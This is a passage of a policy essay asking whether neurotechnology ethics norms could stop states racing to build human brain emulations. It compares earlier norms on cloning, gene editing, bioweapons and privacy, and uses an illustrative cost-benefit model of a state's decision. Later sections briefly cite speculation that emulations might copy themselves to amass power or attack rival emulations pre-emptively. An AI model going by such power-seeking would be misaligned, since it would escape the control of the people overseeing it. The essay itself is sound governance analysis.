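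The guidelines favour devices that restore lost abilities, but they also support some exploration of non-medical uses, such as regulating attention, sleep or memory, under strict rules and where the benefit is clear. They carry no penalties of their own. A 2023 regulation on science ethics has more legal force and requires a second review by outside experts for certain high-risk research, including clinical studies of implanted interfaces.

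Meanwhile, the Chinese government has been trying to speed up the brain-computer interface industry. In 2025, seven government bodies, led by the industry ministry and the state planning agency, issued a plan that calls for breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030.

China's ethics guidelines and its industrial plan don't necessarily conflict. A company that injured its first patients would set the whole industry back, so a government that wants to build the industry quickly has good reason to insist on careful trials. The guidelines are therefore partly there to help the industry grow, and they give officials no reason to slow it down. No Chinese project is known to have stopped or changed course because of them.

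The Chinese research closest to emulation falls outside the guidelines in any case, because it does not involve an interface with a living person. This research includes the Fudan simulation and the mapping of macaque monkey brains under China's national brain programme, which began in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan.

### Do researchers follow the guidance?

Almost no one has checked whether ethics rules have shaped the big public brain projects. Robertson, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, reviewed 51 articles that proposed ethical guidelines for neurotechnology. They report that the guidelines differ in scope and advice, so people are often confused by them and follow them inconsistently, and that critics find them too vague to put into practice. Both points come from earlier studies, and the reviewers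 did not measure compliance themselves. Only six of the articles discussed legislation, while 25 discussed social responsibility and accountability.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. The Human Brain Project's ethics team turned down requests for checklists because it wanted researchers to keep thinking about misuse. Ulnicane and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the problems early-stage research will cause. A checklist from 2013, for example, would probably have missed whole-brain connectomes, and a scientist who had completed it might have felt free to stop thinking about misuse.

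But a foreign government can't verify a conversation. For the United States and China to know whether each other's laboratories were respecting a limit on emulation, they would need a rule that a visitor could check, such as written consent to emulation for every donated brain or a public register of whole-brain scans. None of the three programmes is known to have adopted either.

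## Have similar norms restrained states before?

The neurotechnology standards are too new to have been tested by a government that badly wanted to break them, but older norms have been. Governments have tried to stop human cloning and the editing of babies' genes, banned biological weapons, and written soft law on privacy and AI. The same questions apply to each case: what the norm forbade, how binding it was, how much states wanted the forbidden thing, whether outsiders could see a breach, and what happened.

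### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), is the best-known account of how norms spread among states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. At first, campaigners have to persuade governments one by one. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and others adopt it quickly. They often do so without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to fit in and look legitimate. Eventually hardly anyone questions the norm. For example, women's suffrage took over 80 years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to win its first 20 countries, then about 48 more followed in the next 20 years.

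Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put a norm's tipping point at adoption by about a third of all states. The norm also needs the "critical" states, whose absence would defeat its purpose. For a norm on emulation, these would include the United States and China.

The OECD Recommendation has 39 adherents, well short of a third of states. Far more than a third formally adopted UNESCO's, but it is a long text whose definition of neurotechnology leaves out emulation, and those states have not each decided that emulating people is wrong. On this account, a norm on emulation has barely begun.

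The theory also suggests that norms spread more easily if they are clear and specific, if they resemble a norm people already accept, or if they protect innocent people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. Emulation fits the last condition poorly, because the donor is dead or willing. That could change if the public came to see the emulations themselves as victims. Campaigners might also present emulation as a kind of cloning, which most people already reject.

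When states break a norm, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence that the norm exists in the states' attempts to justify themselves. In the 1990s, for example, the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea. A government that saw nothing wrong with mines would not have felt the need to explain.

Land mines also show how a norm can weaken. About 60 governments supported a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of the year. The United States, Russia and China all opposed it, and the political scientist Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a norm take off. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, saying that the threat from Russia had grown. An emulation race would start from the same kind of fear, and the neurotechnology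 Recommendations don't even require a state to give notice before abandoning them.

States often choose soft law because it is easier to agree on than a treaty, takes away less sovereignty, and lets governments with different aims compromise. It also suits a technology whose future nobody can predict. So governments may have been sincere when they chose Recommendations for neurotechnology, although the choice would also suit a government that intended to ignore them.

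### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. In 1997, UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which says that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings, shall not be permitted". The wording is much firmer than anything in the neurotechnology Recommendations, but the declaration is also soft law. UNESCO's introduction to it refers to a "moral commitment".

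In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) explains that they didn't get one because governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. Some governments would not ban reproductive cloning alone, because that might seem to approve research cloning. Others wanted the research and would not sign a ban on both.

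The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records the votes on human cloning. In November 2003, a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly settled for a declaration in March 2005, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. The declaration asks governments to ban human cloning so far as it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life, which leaves each government to decide when it does.

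China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea voted against the non-binding UN declaration on human cloning, which the United States supported. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning said the declaration would not affect that work. In this case, states wanted to continue the research and refused to give it up.

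UNESCO tried again in 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and renewed it in 2010. Langlois, who sat in on some of the meetings, reports that the American delegation was perplexed to see the idea return. Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, now preferred the status quo. The committee dropped the matter in 2011. Its experts called for a ban again in 2015, but no treaty has followed.

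Some binding law on human cloning exists at the national and regional levels. *Human Cloning Policies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, gives an undated count of about 46 countries with a formal ban, less than a quarter of all countries. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol, which 23 of its 47 members had ratified when Langlois wrote. In the United States, members of Congress introduced many bills after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The country still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning.

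Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in countries without a ban. This is only limited evidence that a weak norm can restrain states, because safety explains much of it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and people on both sides of the ethical argument mostly agreed that trying it on humans would be too dangerous.

Governments also had little to gain from cloning people. A clone of a great physicist would be a baby with the physicist's genes, who would need 25 years of education and might choose another career.

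### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. UNESCO's 1997 declaration was much vaguer about this than about cloning, saying only that such interventions "could be contrary to human dignity" and asking a committee to look into them.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them less vulnerable to HIV. China already had rules against this, which the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) describes. Ethics guidelines from 2003 allowed scientists to edit embryos for research, but not to implant them or grow them beyond 14 days. The guidelines had no penalties. Separate rules on fertility treatment banned genetic manipulation for reproduction, and clinics that broke them could be fined at most 30,000 yuan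 (about $4,300). The criminal code did not mention gene-edited babies.

He Jiankui and two collaborators forged ethics documents, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the forgery is evidence that they knew the norm and took it seriously enough to fake compliance, though it did not stop them. A court convicted He of illegal medical practice, a general offence, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

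China then made it a crime, from 1 March 2021, to implant edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison. The Hastings Center notes that the crime comes under illegal medical practice by unqualified people, so it is somewhat unclear how it would apply to a licensed doctor. In 2024, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (2024), the science ministry went further and issued a guideline that rules out any clinical research on heritable editing, though a guideline is again soft law.

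Gene editing is stronger evidence for the power of norms than cloning, because China cares a great deal about the technology. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, describes how successive government plans made gene editing a strategic field, with large budgets and the aim of technological self-reliance. China still made one use of it a crime, but that use was the least strategic one. The plans focus on crops, livestock, cancer treatment and laboratory research on embryos, which the ban does not cover.

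Enforcement may also be hard. Li warns that investigators would struggle to collect evidence about such specialised experiments, and that several departments share supervision. A prosecutor investigating an emulation laboratory would have the same trouble.

Japan has followed a similar path without a scandal of its own. Its guidelines prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalties, as Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025) reported. In July 2026 parliament passed a law with penalties of up to 10 years in prison. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, scientists may still do basic research, but they must send their plans to the central government and wait up to 60 days before starting. The government can order them to change or suspend the work.

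The 60-day rule is worth copying. It applies to the research, long before anyone is pregnant, and officials learn from it who is working on what. A similar rule for whole-brain scans would give a government early notice of any private emulation project in its territory, but other governments would not learn from it about a government-run project.

Companies are now putting pressure on the norm. Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that were reportedly considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin wants to prove the benefits outweigh the risks. A third company, Preventive, has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Preventive says it is still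 doing preclinical research.

Scientists have mostly defended the norm. Three professional bodies repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Researchers at Columbia University who edited human embryos in the laboratory wrote that clinical use "remains premature", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

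He Jiankui's experiment remains the only known case of embryo gene editing that led to births. One known breach in eight years is a good record for a technique that is fairly cheap and that some parents and investors clearly want.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest test of the four, because it was meant to restrain governments themselves. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and now binds almost every country, but it has never had inspectors.

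The United States had already given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers doubted that these weapons would add much for a country with nuclear weapons, so the treaty banned weapons the United States no longer wanted.

The Soviet Union valued biological weapons more. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but before ratifying it in 1975 it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes that worked on weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its biological agents included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

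In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials said publicly in 1980 that they suspected the real cause, but they had no right to inspect the plant. They could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The outside world learned the details from people who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

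The cover story about meat also meets Finnemore and Sikkink's test. Soviet leaders knew that the world disapproved of biological weapons, and they chose to lie rather than argue that the weapons were justified. But the norm affected their public statements much more than their weapons production.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same thing. An unverified promise had not reassured him in more than a decade, but he changed his mind after touring American sites for a couple of weeks in December 1991. This is probably the most useful lesson in the record for a government that wants to prevent an emulation race.

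Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. States would raise the same two objections to inspections of brain-imaging centres. The objection about secrets would have some merit, because an inspector who could check a connectome could also copy it.

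The convention was not a complete failure. Most states have never made biological weapons, though many could have afforded to. States that break the treaty in secret also work more slowly, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued, because secrecy keeps specialists from sharing what they know. Secrecy would slow an emulation programme in the same way, since such a programme depends on skills that people learn from one another in the lab.

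### When soft law becomes binding

The Chinese and Japanese embryo rules began as guidelines without penalties, and breaking them later became a crime. The OECD's privacy guidelines are the usual example of the same process on a larger scale.

The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980. They set out eight principles, including that organisations should collect personal data for a stated purpose and let people see the data held about them. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 and New Zealand's of 1993 both cite the guidelines, and Japan's later laws drew on them.

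Existing laws and business interests favoured the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. Sweden, West Germany, France and the United States already had privacy statutes, so the guidelines partly codified what some members were doing. Businesses wanted similar rules in every country so that data could cross borders. Governments therefore made trade easier by turning the guidelines into law, whereas a government that restricted its own emulation programme would give up an advantage.

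They also allowed exceptions for national security, with the only limits being that these should be few and known to the public. Legislators used these exceptions. Australia's act, for example, exempts the country's intelligence agencies.

The case that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI has restrained states is weaker. The Recommendation opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which governments rate how people behave. The EU's AI Act also bans social scoring, but the European Commission proposed that ban before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. Dozens of countries have since used UNESCO's method for assessing how ready they are for AI, but it is hard to point to a law that would not exist without the Recommendation.

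The binding rules on AI have the same gap as the privacy laws. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence. When soft law of this kind becomes binding, it covers companies, hospitals and ordinary ministries but tends to exempt the parts of government most likely to run an emulation race.

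| Norm | What it forbade | How binding | Value to states | Could outsiders see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | making a cloned baby | soft law worldwide, statutes in some countries | almost none | probably, with a DNA test | no known breach |
| Heritable genome editing | starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | soft law, then criminal law in China and Japan | low so far | only if someone talked or tested the child | one known case, then tougher laws |
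| Biological weapons | developing, making or keeping them | treaty without inspectors | high for the Soviet Union, low for most others | rarely | the Soviet Union cheated until it collapsed, while most states complied |
| OECD privacy guidelines (1980) | collecting or using personal data unfairly | soft law, then statutes | high for security agencies | sometimes, through complaints and leaks | law in many countries, with security exemptions |
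| UNESCO AI Recommendation (2021) | social scoring and mass surveillance, among other things | soft law | high for some governments | sometimes | little law that clearly comes from it |

### How emulation compares

The rules on cloning and editing draw a clear line by forbidding one act that everybody can recognise, putting the embryo in a womb. None of the neurotechnology standards draws a line like this for emulation. Governments could draw one, for instance, at the first run of a model of a particular person's brain. They would still have to say how accurate the model must be, and a state could claim that its own was only a generic simulation.

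Human emulation now has about as much law against it as cloning had before 1997. The biological weapons case suggests that a treaty alone would do little to restrain a great power that wanted emulations badly enough. The law on genome editing suggests that penalties are useful against individuals.

**Value.** Emulation differs from cloning and genome editing most in its value to a state. An emulated weapons designer could start work at once, while a cloned or edited child is of no use to a government for decades, if ever. If that is right, biological weapons are a closer comparison, though emulations might be much more valuable than those weapons because they could do research. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, emulation becomes less valuable and cloning becomes a better comparison.

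An emulation would be harder to detect than a child with edited genes, because it is a computer file, while a child can be DNA tested. The imaging would be easier to spot, since it would need thousands of microscopes, but the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that even a large project can stay hidden. Tens of thousands of people worked on it behind a civilian front, and outsiders had no proof for well over a decade. Satellites and leaks would make that harder now, but a brain-imaging centre would also have a much better cover story than an anthrax factory, because most of its work really could be medical.

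Most of the successes in limiting cloning and gene editing are cases of governments restraining scientists and clinics, which they are well able to do. The Chinese state could arrest the scientist He Jiankui, for example. In an emulation race, the government itself would be breaking the norm, as in the Soviet Union, and would face no threat of arrest.

China took 17 years to get from guidelines to a criminal statute, and passed the statute only after someone broke the guidelines. If the 2025 UNESCO Recommendation led to binding law at the same pace, the law would arrive in about 2042, a few years before Schons's date for a human emulation, but a single example is a poor basis for a forecast. A scandal would also do less good with emulation than it did with gene editing. After the gene-edited twins were born, governments could still prevent the next case. If the first breach were a working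 emulation in a rival's laboratory, other states might speed up their own work.

### Was it the norm or a lack of interest?

A sceptic could explain nearly all of this without norms. States gave up cloning babies because they had no wish to do it, but kept research cloning because some of them wanted it. China banned edited babies and went on investing in gene editing. The United States renounced biological weapons after deciding that it didn't need them, while the Soviet Union kept its own because it thought they were necessary. On this view, the cloning and genome-editing norms only described what states were going to do anyway, and they make soft law look far stronger than it is.

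Lack of interest mostly explains why governments have not pursued embryo editing, but it explains the restraint of scientists and companies less well. Some parents would pay for edited embryos, investors have backed firms that hope to supply them, and fertility clinics exist in most countries. Safety concerns are part of the reason scientists and companies have held back, but so are the law and the disapproval of colleagues. Others in the field noticed when He Jiankui lost his university post and went to prison after creating the first gene-edited babies.

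The best reply in defence of norms is that a state's interests can change, and a norm that comes early enough may keep a group with a stake in the technology from forming. A state comes to want a technology partly because somebody inside it has built a laboratory, hired staff and written a plan that promises results. No defence ministry is known to have had a human cloning office, so when diplomats discussed a ban, nobody had a budget to defend. In the Soviet Union, the weapons institutes and their patrons were already powerful by the time of the treaty, and they grew afterwards.

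This is hard to prove, because the evidence would be programmes that nobody proposed. It fits the difference between the cases, but so does the sceptic's explanation.

On either view, emulation today is more like cloning in 1997 than biological weapons in 1972. The field is still tiny, and a ban on running human emulations would not require states to give up anything they now have. Once someone has convincingly emulated a mouse, at least one government ministry will probably have a funded laboratory and a reason to oppose a ban.

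## Would the norms change a state's decision to race?

A government deciding whether to race would weigh what it could gain by being first against the cost of the programme and the consequences if others found out. Norms can affect each part of that calculation. A simple rule shows how, though it is only an illustration and all its numbers are invented. The state goes ahead if

p × V > C + q × S

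- p is how much the programme adds to the state's chance of being first.
- V is the stake, or how much better off the state would be if it came first than if a rival did.
- C is the cost of the programme.
- q is the chance that outsiders expose it.
- S is the penalty if they do, such as sanctions, lost allies or a scandal at home.

### A worked example

Suppose the programme adds 30 percentage points to the state's chance of being first (p = 0.3). The stake is 100 and the programme costs 10. The programme has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would bring a penalty of 20. The expected gain is 30 and the expected cost is only 14, so the state goes ahead.

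Under stronger norms, consent rules and reviews would make the programme more expensive (C = 12), disclosure duties would make exposure more likely (q = 0.5), and a clear prohibition would increase the penalty (S = 30). If a rival verifiably stopped its own programme, that would lower the stake, to 50 in this example.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak norms, rival racing | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 | go ahead |
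| Strong norms, rival racing | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 12 + 0.5 × 30 = 27 | go ahead |
| Weak norms, rival's halt verified | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 | go ahead, just |
| Strong norms, rival's halt verified | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 12 + 0.5 × 30 = 27 | stop |

The stronger norms nearly double the expected cost of racing, but the stake is so high that the state still races. If only the rival halts, that isn't quite enough to stop the state either. The state stops only if the stronger norms are in place and the rival also halts.

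The state races if the stake is above about 47 under the weak norms, or above 90 under the strong ones. Norms are therefore most likely to change the decision of a government that thinks emulation would be valuable but not decisive. If AI already did most of the work the state wanted from emulations, the stake might fall to 40, and even the weak norms would be enough to keep it from racing.

Norms would also discourage trailing states before leading ones. A state with a lower chance of winning (p = 0.2) would expect to gain 20, so it would race under the weak norms and give up under the strong ones.

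The rival's halt has to be verified, because a cautious government would leave the stake close to 100 if it had only a promise. The online essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* describes verification as a historical weak point of nuclear arms control, since one side may be arming while the other is not.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each state's decision affects the other's. If strong norms stopped one state from racing and the other could see that it had stopped, the stake would fall for both. The stake could also rise for both if each saw the other hurrying.

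The penalty may be unrealistic too. A state that won the race might be too powerful for anyone to punish, so the penalty would fall only on the losers. And if the stakes were that high, a rival might sabotage or attack the programme before it finished. Attacks might remain a danger once emulations existed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that emulations that feared rival emulations might have reason to attack first.

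Governments also don't know these numbers. A ministry that wants the budget will overstate its chance of winning, and a frightened cabinet will overstate the stake. Shulman (2011) described a similar pressure in AI, where the prospect of overwhelming military advantage can discourage slowing down. But some officials might refuse to copy people whatever the odds because they think it is wrong, and a rule that weighs losses against gains doesn't account for them.

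### How norms could backfire

Strong norms might lead a state to keep its programme secret. If the state in the example announced its programme, exposure would be certain (q = 1) and the expected cost under the strong norms would be 12 + 30 = 42. That exceeds the gain of 30, so the state would abandon an open programme, but a secret one would still be worthwhile because its expected cost would be 27. Outsiders could not then check how the programme treated its donors or its emulations, and rivals would have to guess how far it had progressed.

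However, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it somewhat implausible that a single sealed-off project could develop a human emulation without leaks.

Work could also move to countries with looser rules. In the World Economic Forum article *We're at neurotechnology's regulatory frontier*, Pintarelli urges governments to align their rules to avoid this "regulatory arbitrage". For emulation, this is still only a plausible risk. A team could image a donated brain in one country and build the model in another, since the later steps need only data and computers. The field is so small that one good laboratory moving abroad could give the host government a real advantage.

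Norms also restrain some governments much more than others. Suppose two rivals each expect to gain 25. One has a free press and independent courts, so it faces the full cost of 27 and stops. The other controls its newspapers and has few allies to lose, so its expected cost is only 11 (C = 10, q = 0.1, S = 10) and it carries on. The first government would then fall behind, as it had feared, and might drop the norms to catch up.

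The focus on health could also bring emulation closer. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, the UNESCO Recommendation calls on states to invest in neurotechnology research for the public good (paragraph 71) and calls for tax incentives, grants and awards for medical applications (paragraph 79). Most of this money will probably go to devices for patients, but some may pay for better ways to image and model the brain. If medical budgets had already paid for half of the programme in the example, C would fall from 12 to 6 and the expected cost under the strong norms from 27 to 21.

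This effect is hard to avoid, and few people would want to, because the same research may help patients with dementia or epilepsy. The effect also fits what supporters of the norms want. Pintarelli writes that governing neurotechnology "is not about slowing progress", and she thinks good regulation helps innovation grow.

### Warning, vocabulary and refusal

Norms can be useful even to a government that doubts they will stop anyone. 80,000 Hours expects emulation to be more predictable than other forms of AI, because scientists will very probably emulate simple animals such as *C. elegans* before they emulate people. Regular reports on that progress could give governments early warning. UNESCO's 2017 standard on scientific research already comes with checkups every four years, according to LSE's *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions*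 (2020). If a convincing mouse emulation arrived in 2035 and a human one in 2048, reports every four years would give governments at least three chances to react, while the OECD's reports every ten years might give them only one.

UNESCO's Recommendation would help in a crisis by giving diplomats a shared vocabulary. Member states negotiated the text word by word, and its definition of neural data includes the structure of the nervous system. Diplomats who suspected a secret emulation programme could therefore ask about large stores of structural data without first arguing over whether these counted as neural data, although they would still have no agreed definition of emulation.

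The norms could also give scientists grounds to refuse. Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), researchers have the right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience if it undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or is "dual use". They also have the right and responsibility to report their concerns. Employers and funders should protect them from retribution, and should define any exceptions as explicitly and narrowly as possible. The text also covers technicians and students, and it applies regardless of employer or the purpose of the research, so it includes those in defence laboratories.

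Refusals could matter more than the penalty for exposure. If they cut the state's added chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.25, its expected gain would fall to 25. The strong norms impose an expected loss of 27, so they would then stop the programme even if the rival kept racing.

The 2017 standard is soft law, though, and a scientist in a secret programme would need stronger protection. Eckersley said in 2015 that the United States lacked a good system for protecting whistleblowers, especially those with security clearances. A scientist might be able to resign quietly, but could go to prison for revealing the programme.

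### Would slowing emulation be a good thing?

Some people who have studied emulation closely would prefer it to arrive sooner. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that an early arrival is broadly safer, because slower computers would make the effects more gradual. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a ten-year delay would let the same budget run 32 times as many emulations on the first day.

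In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley said the number of copies matters because an emulation could spend money on copies of itself that shared its goals, while rich people today need good managers to turn money into power. A thousand times the resources could therefore give an emulation a thousand times the capacity.

This argument is a problem for the neurotechnology norms, because they have most of their effect when a programme first needs a human brain. A delay at that stage would let computers improve while laboratories perfected their methods on mice, so many emulations could arrive at once when the delay ended. If Eckersley and Sandberg are right, delaying a programme this late could be worse than not delaying it.

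They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers from theft, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if they could not. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software, but think openness helps only if the computers are secure. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

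In a September 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours is not sure that speeding up emulation would be good. Brain scans might help developers build neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying a whole one, and which Bostrom considers less safe than other AI. Emulation might also create two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and then to a more capable AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that its effect on total risk is unclear. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Shulman, Salamon likewise says that emulation would not be a stable resting point, but thinks it might help people build safe AI.

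The LessWrong post makes a stronger case against the research. It argues that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm. A team would have to build working pieces of a brain first, and AI developers could enlarge those pieces and train them into something powerful that was no longer human. An emulated mouse cortex, for example, could be dangerous if others used it this way, long before its makers could emulate a human brain.

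Commenters on the post disagree about connectomics. One argues that a whole-brain map would add little to what is known about the cortex, the part most useful for building AI, because tens of thousands of papers already cover it. The same commenter thinks more could be learned from the map about innate drives such as compassion, which might help developers give AI humane motives. Another commenter prefers emulation to other AI because ordinary scientists could test whether a mouse emulation was accurate. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene also doubted that emulation research would help AI developers much.

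*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post, suggests that both the hopes and the fears about emulation are exaggerated. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. It also finds the safety case for emulation weak unless the world has agreed to pause AI.

Recent progress in AI supports that view. If very powerful AI arrives well before human emulation, emulation cannot make the AI's arrival safer, and AI companies will have little need for pieces of a mouse brain. In that case, the better reasons to slow human emulation are that the emulations might suffer and that a race between states would be dangerous, and neither is a reason to slow medical research on brain tissue.

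A global pause on AI would make emulation more useful for safety, but it would also give states more reason to race for emulations, because they could no longer build stronger AI. Governments negotiating such a pause would need to decide what work on brain emulation to allow.

### Proposals for stronger brakes

Four stronger rules could fill gaps in the present norms. The closest published proposal to any of them is in *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021), which calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

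| Stronger brake | Who has proposed it | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| Name emulation in UNESCO guidance | no known proposal | the penalty (S), slightly |
| Require large connectome projects to disclose their work | no known proposal, though UNIDIR suggests voluntary reports on military neurotechnology | the chance of exposure (q) |
| Ban running human emulations until they meet set conditions | no known proposal for exactly this, but Metzinger's ban would probably cover it | the penalty (S) |
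| Agree a treaty on emulation | no known proposal | the stake (V), if states can verify it |

**UNESCO guidance** would be the easiest to achieve. Without reopening the Recommendation, UNESCO could add a question to the ethical impact assessment it plans to give governments, such as whether a project aims to reproduce the working of a particular person's brain. Officials would then know to look for emulation, even though UNESCO's definition of neurotechnology doesn't include the word. A great power would hardly change its plans because of the question, but its scientists could cite it when they raised concerns.

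A disclosure rule could spare ordinary laboratories by setting a size threshold. The MICrONS and H01 maps each cover about a cubic millimetre. A duty to register any mammalian project larger than ten cubic millimetres would exempt work of that size but cover the American plan to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or roughly 17 cubic millimetres. It would also apply years before anyone needed a human donor, which would avoid the problem of acting too late.

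A secret programme would not register. But if every civilian centre did, an unregistered building full of electron microscopes would be more suspicious.

Lifeboat Foundation's *As brain organoids grow increasingly complex* reports that 17 scientists and bioethicists have called for an international body to monitor research on neural organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Governments could ask such a body to keep the register of connectome projects too.

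**A ban on running human emulations.** Metzinger argues for a moratorium because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on a huge scale. He wants research on these questions to continue, and would lift, refine or extend the ban as people learned more. He acknowledges that this research might produce the first artificial suffering.

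His wording would give a state an easy excuse. A ministry could cite Tononi and Koch's view that ordinary computers have almost no consciousness, and deny that it was knowingly risking anything. The ban's expiry date is also a problem, because Schons expects a human emulation by the late 2040s, just before the ban would end. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the whole argument for the ban rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated.

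A ban on running human emulations would not require anyone to settle what consciousness is. It could end when a project met certain conditions rather than on a fixed date. These conditions might include the donor's specific consent, a limit on copies, outside inspection and an agreed procedure for stopping the emulation without deleting it. The Latin American and Iberian proposal to ban digital twins of the dead is close to such a ban, but it has no such conditions and does not cover living donors.

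As with gene editing, the ban would probably work better against companies and universities than against a government, which could run the model in any large computing centre.

Only a treaty, or a less formal agreement that states could verify, would directly lower the stakes for both sides. Imaging is much easier to detect than a finished map or model, so the agreement would need to limit the imaging of whole human brains, and inspections would have to begin before anyone completed a human connectome.

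The LessWrong post argues that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could delay AI research considerably, even if nobody can stop people from thinking about it. One commenter considers that much restraint extremely unlikely, partly because researchers sincerely believe that their own dangerous work makes the world safer. The argument applies to emulation too. Scientists on a national emulation programme might just as sincerely believe that they were curing dementia or protecting their country.

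Before agreeing to a treaty, rivals could make trial visits to each other's imaging centres to find out what inspectors could verify without copying the data.
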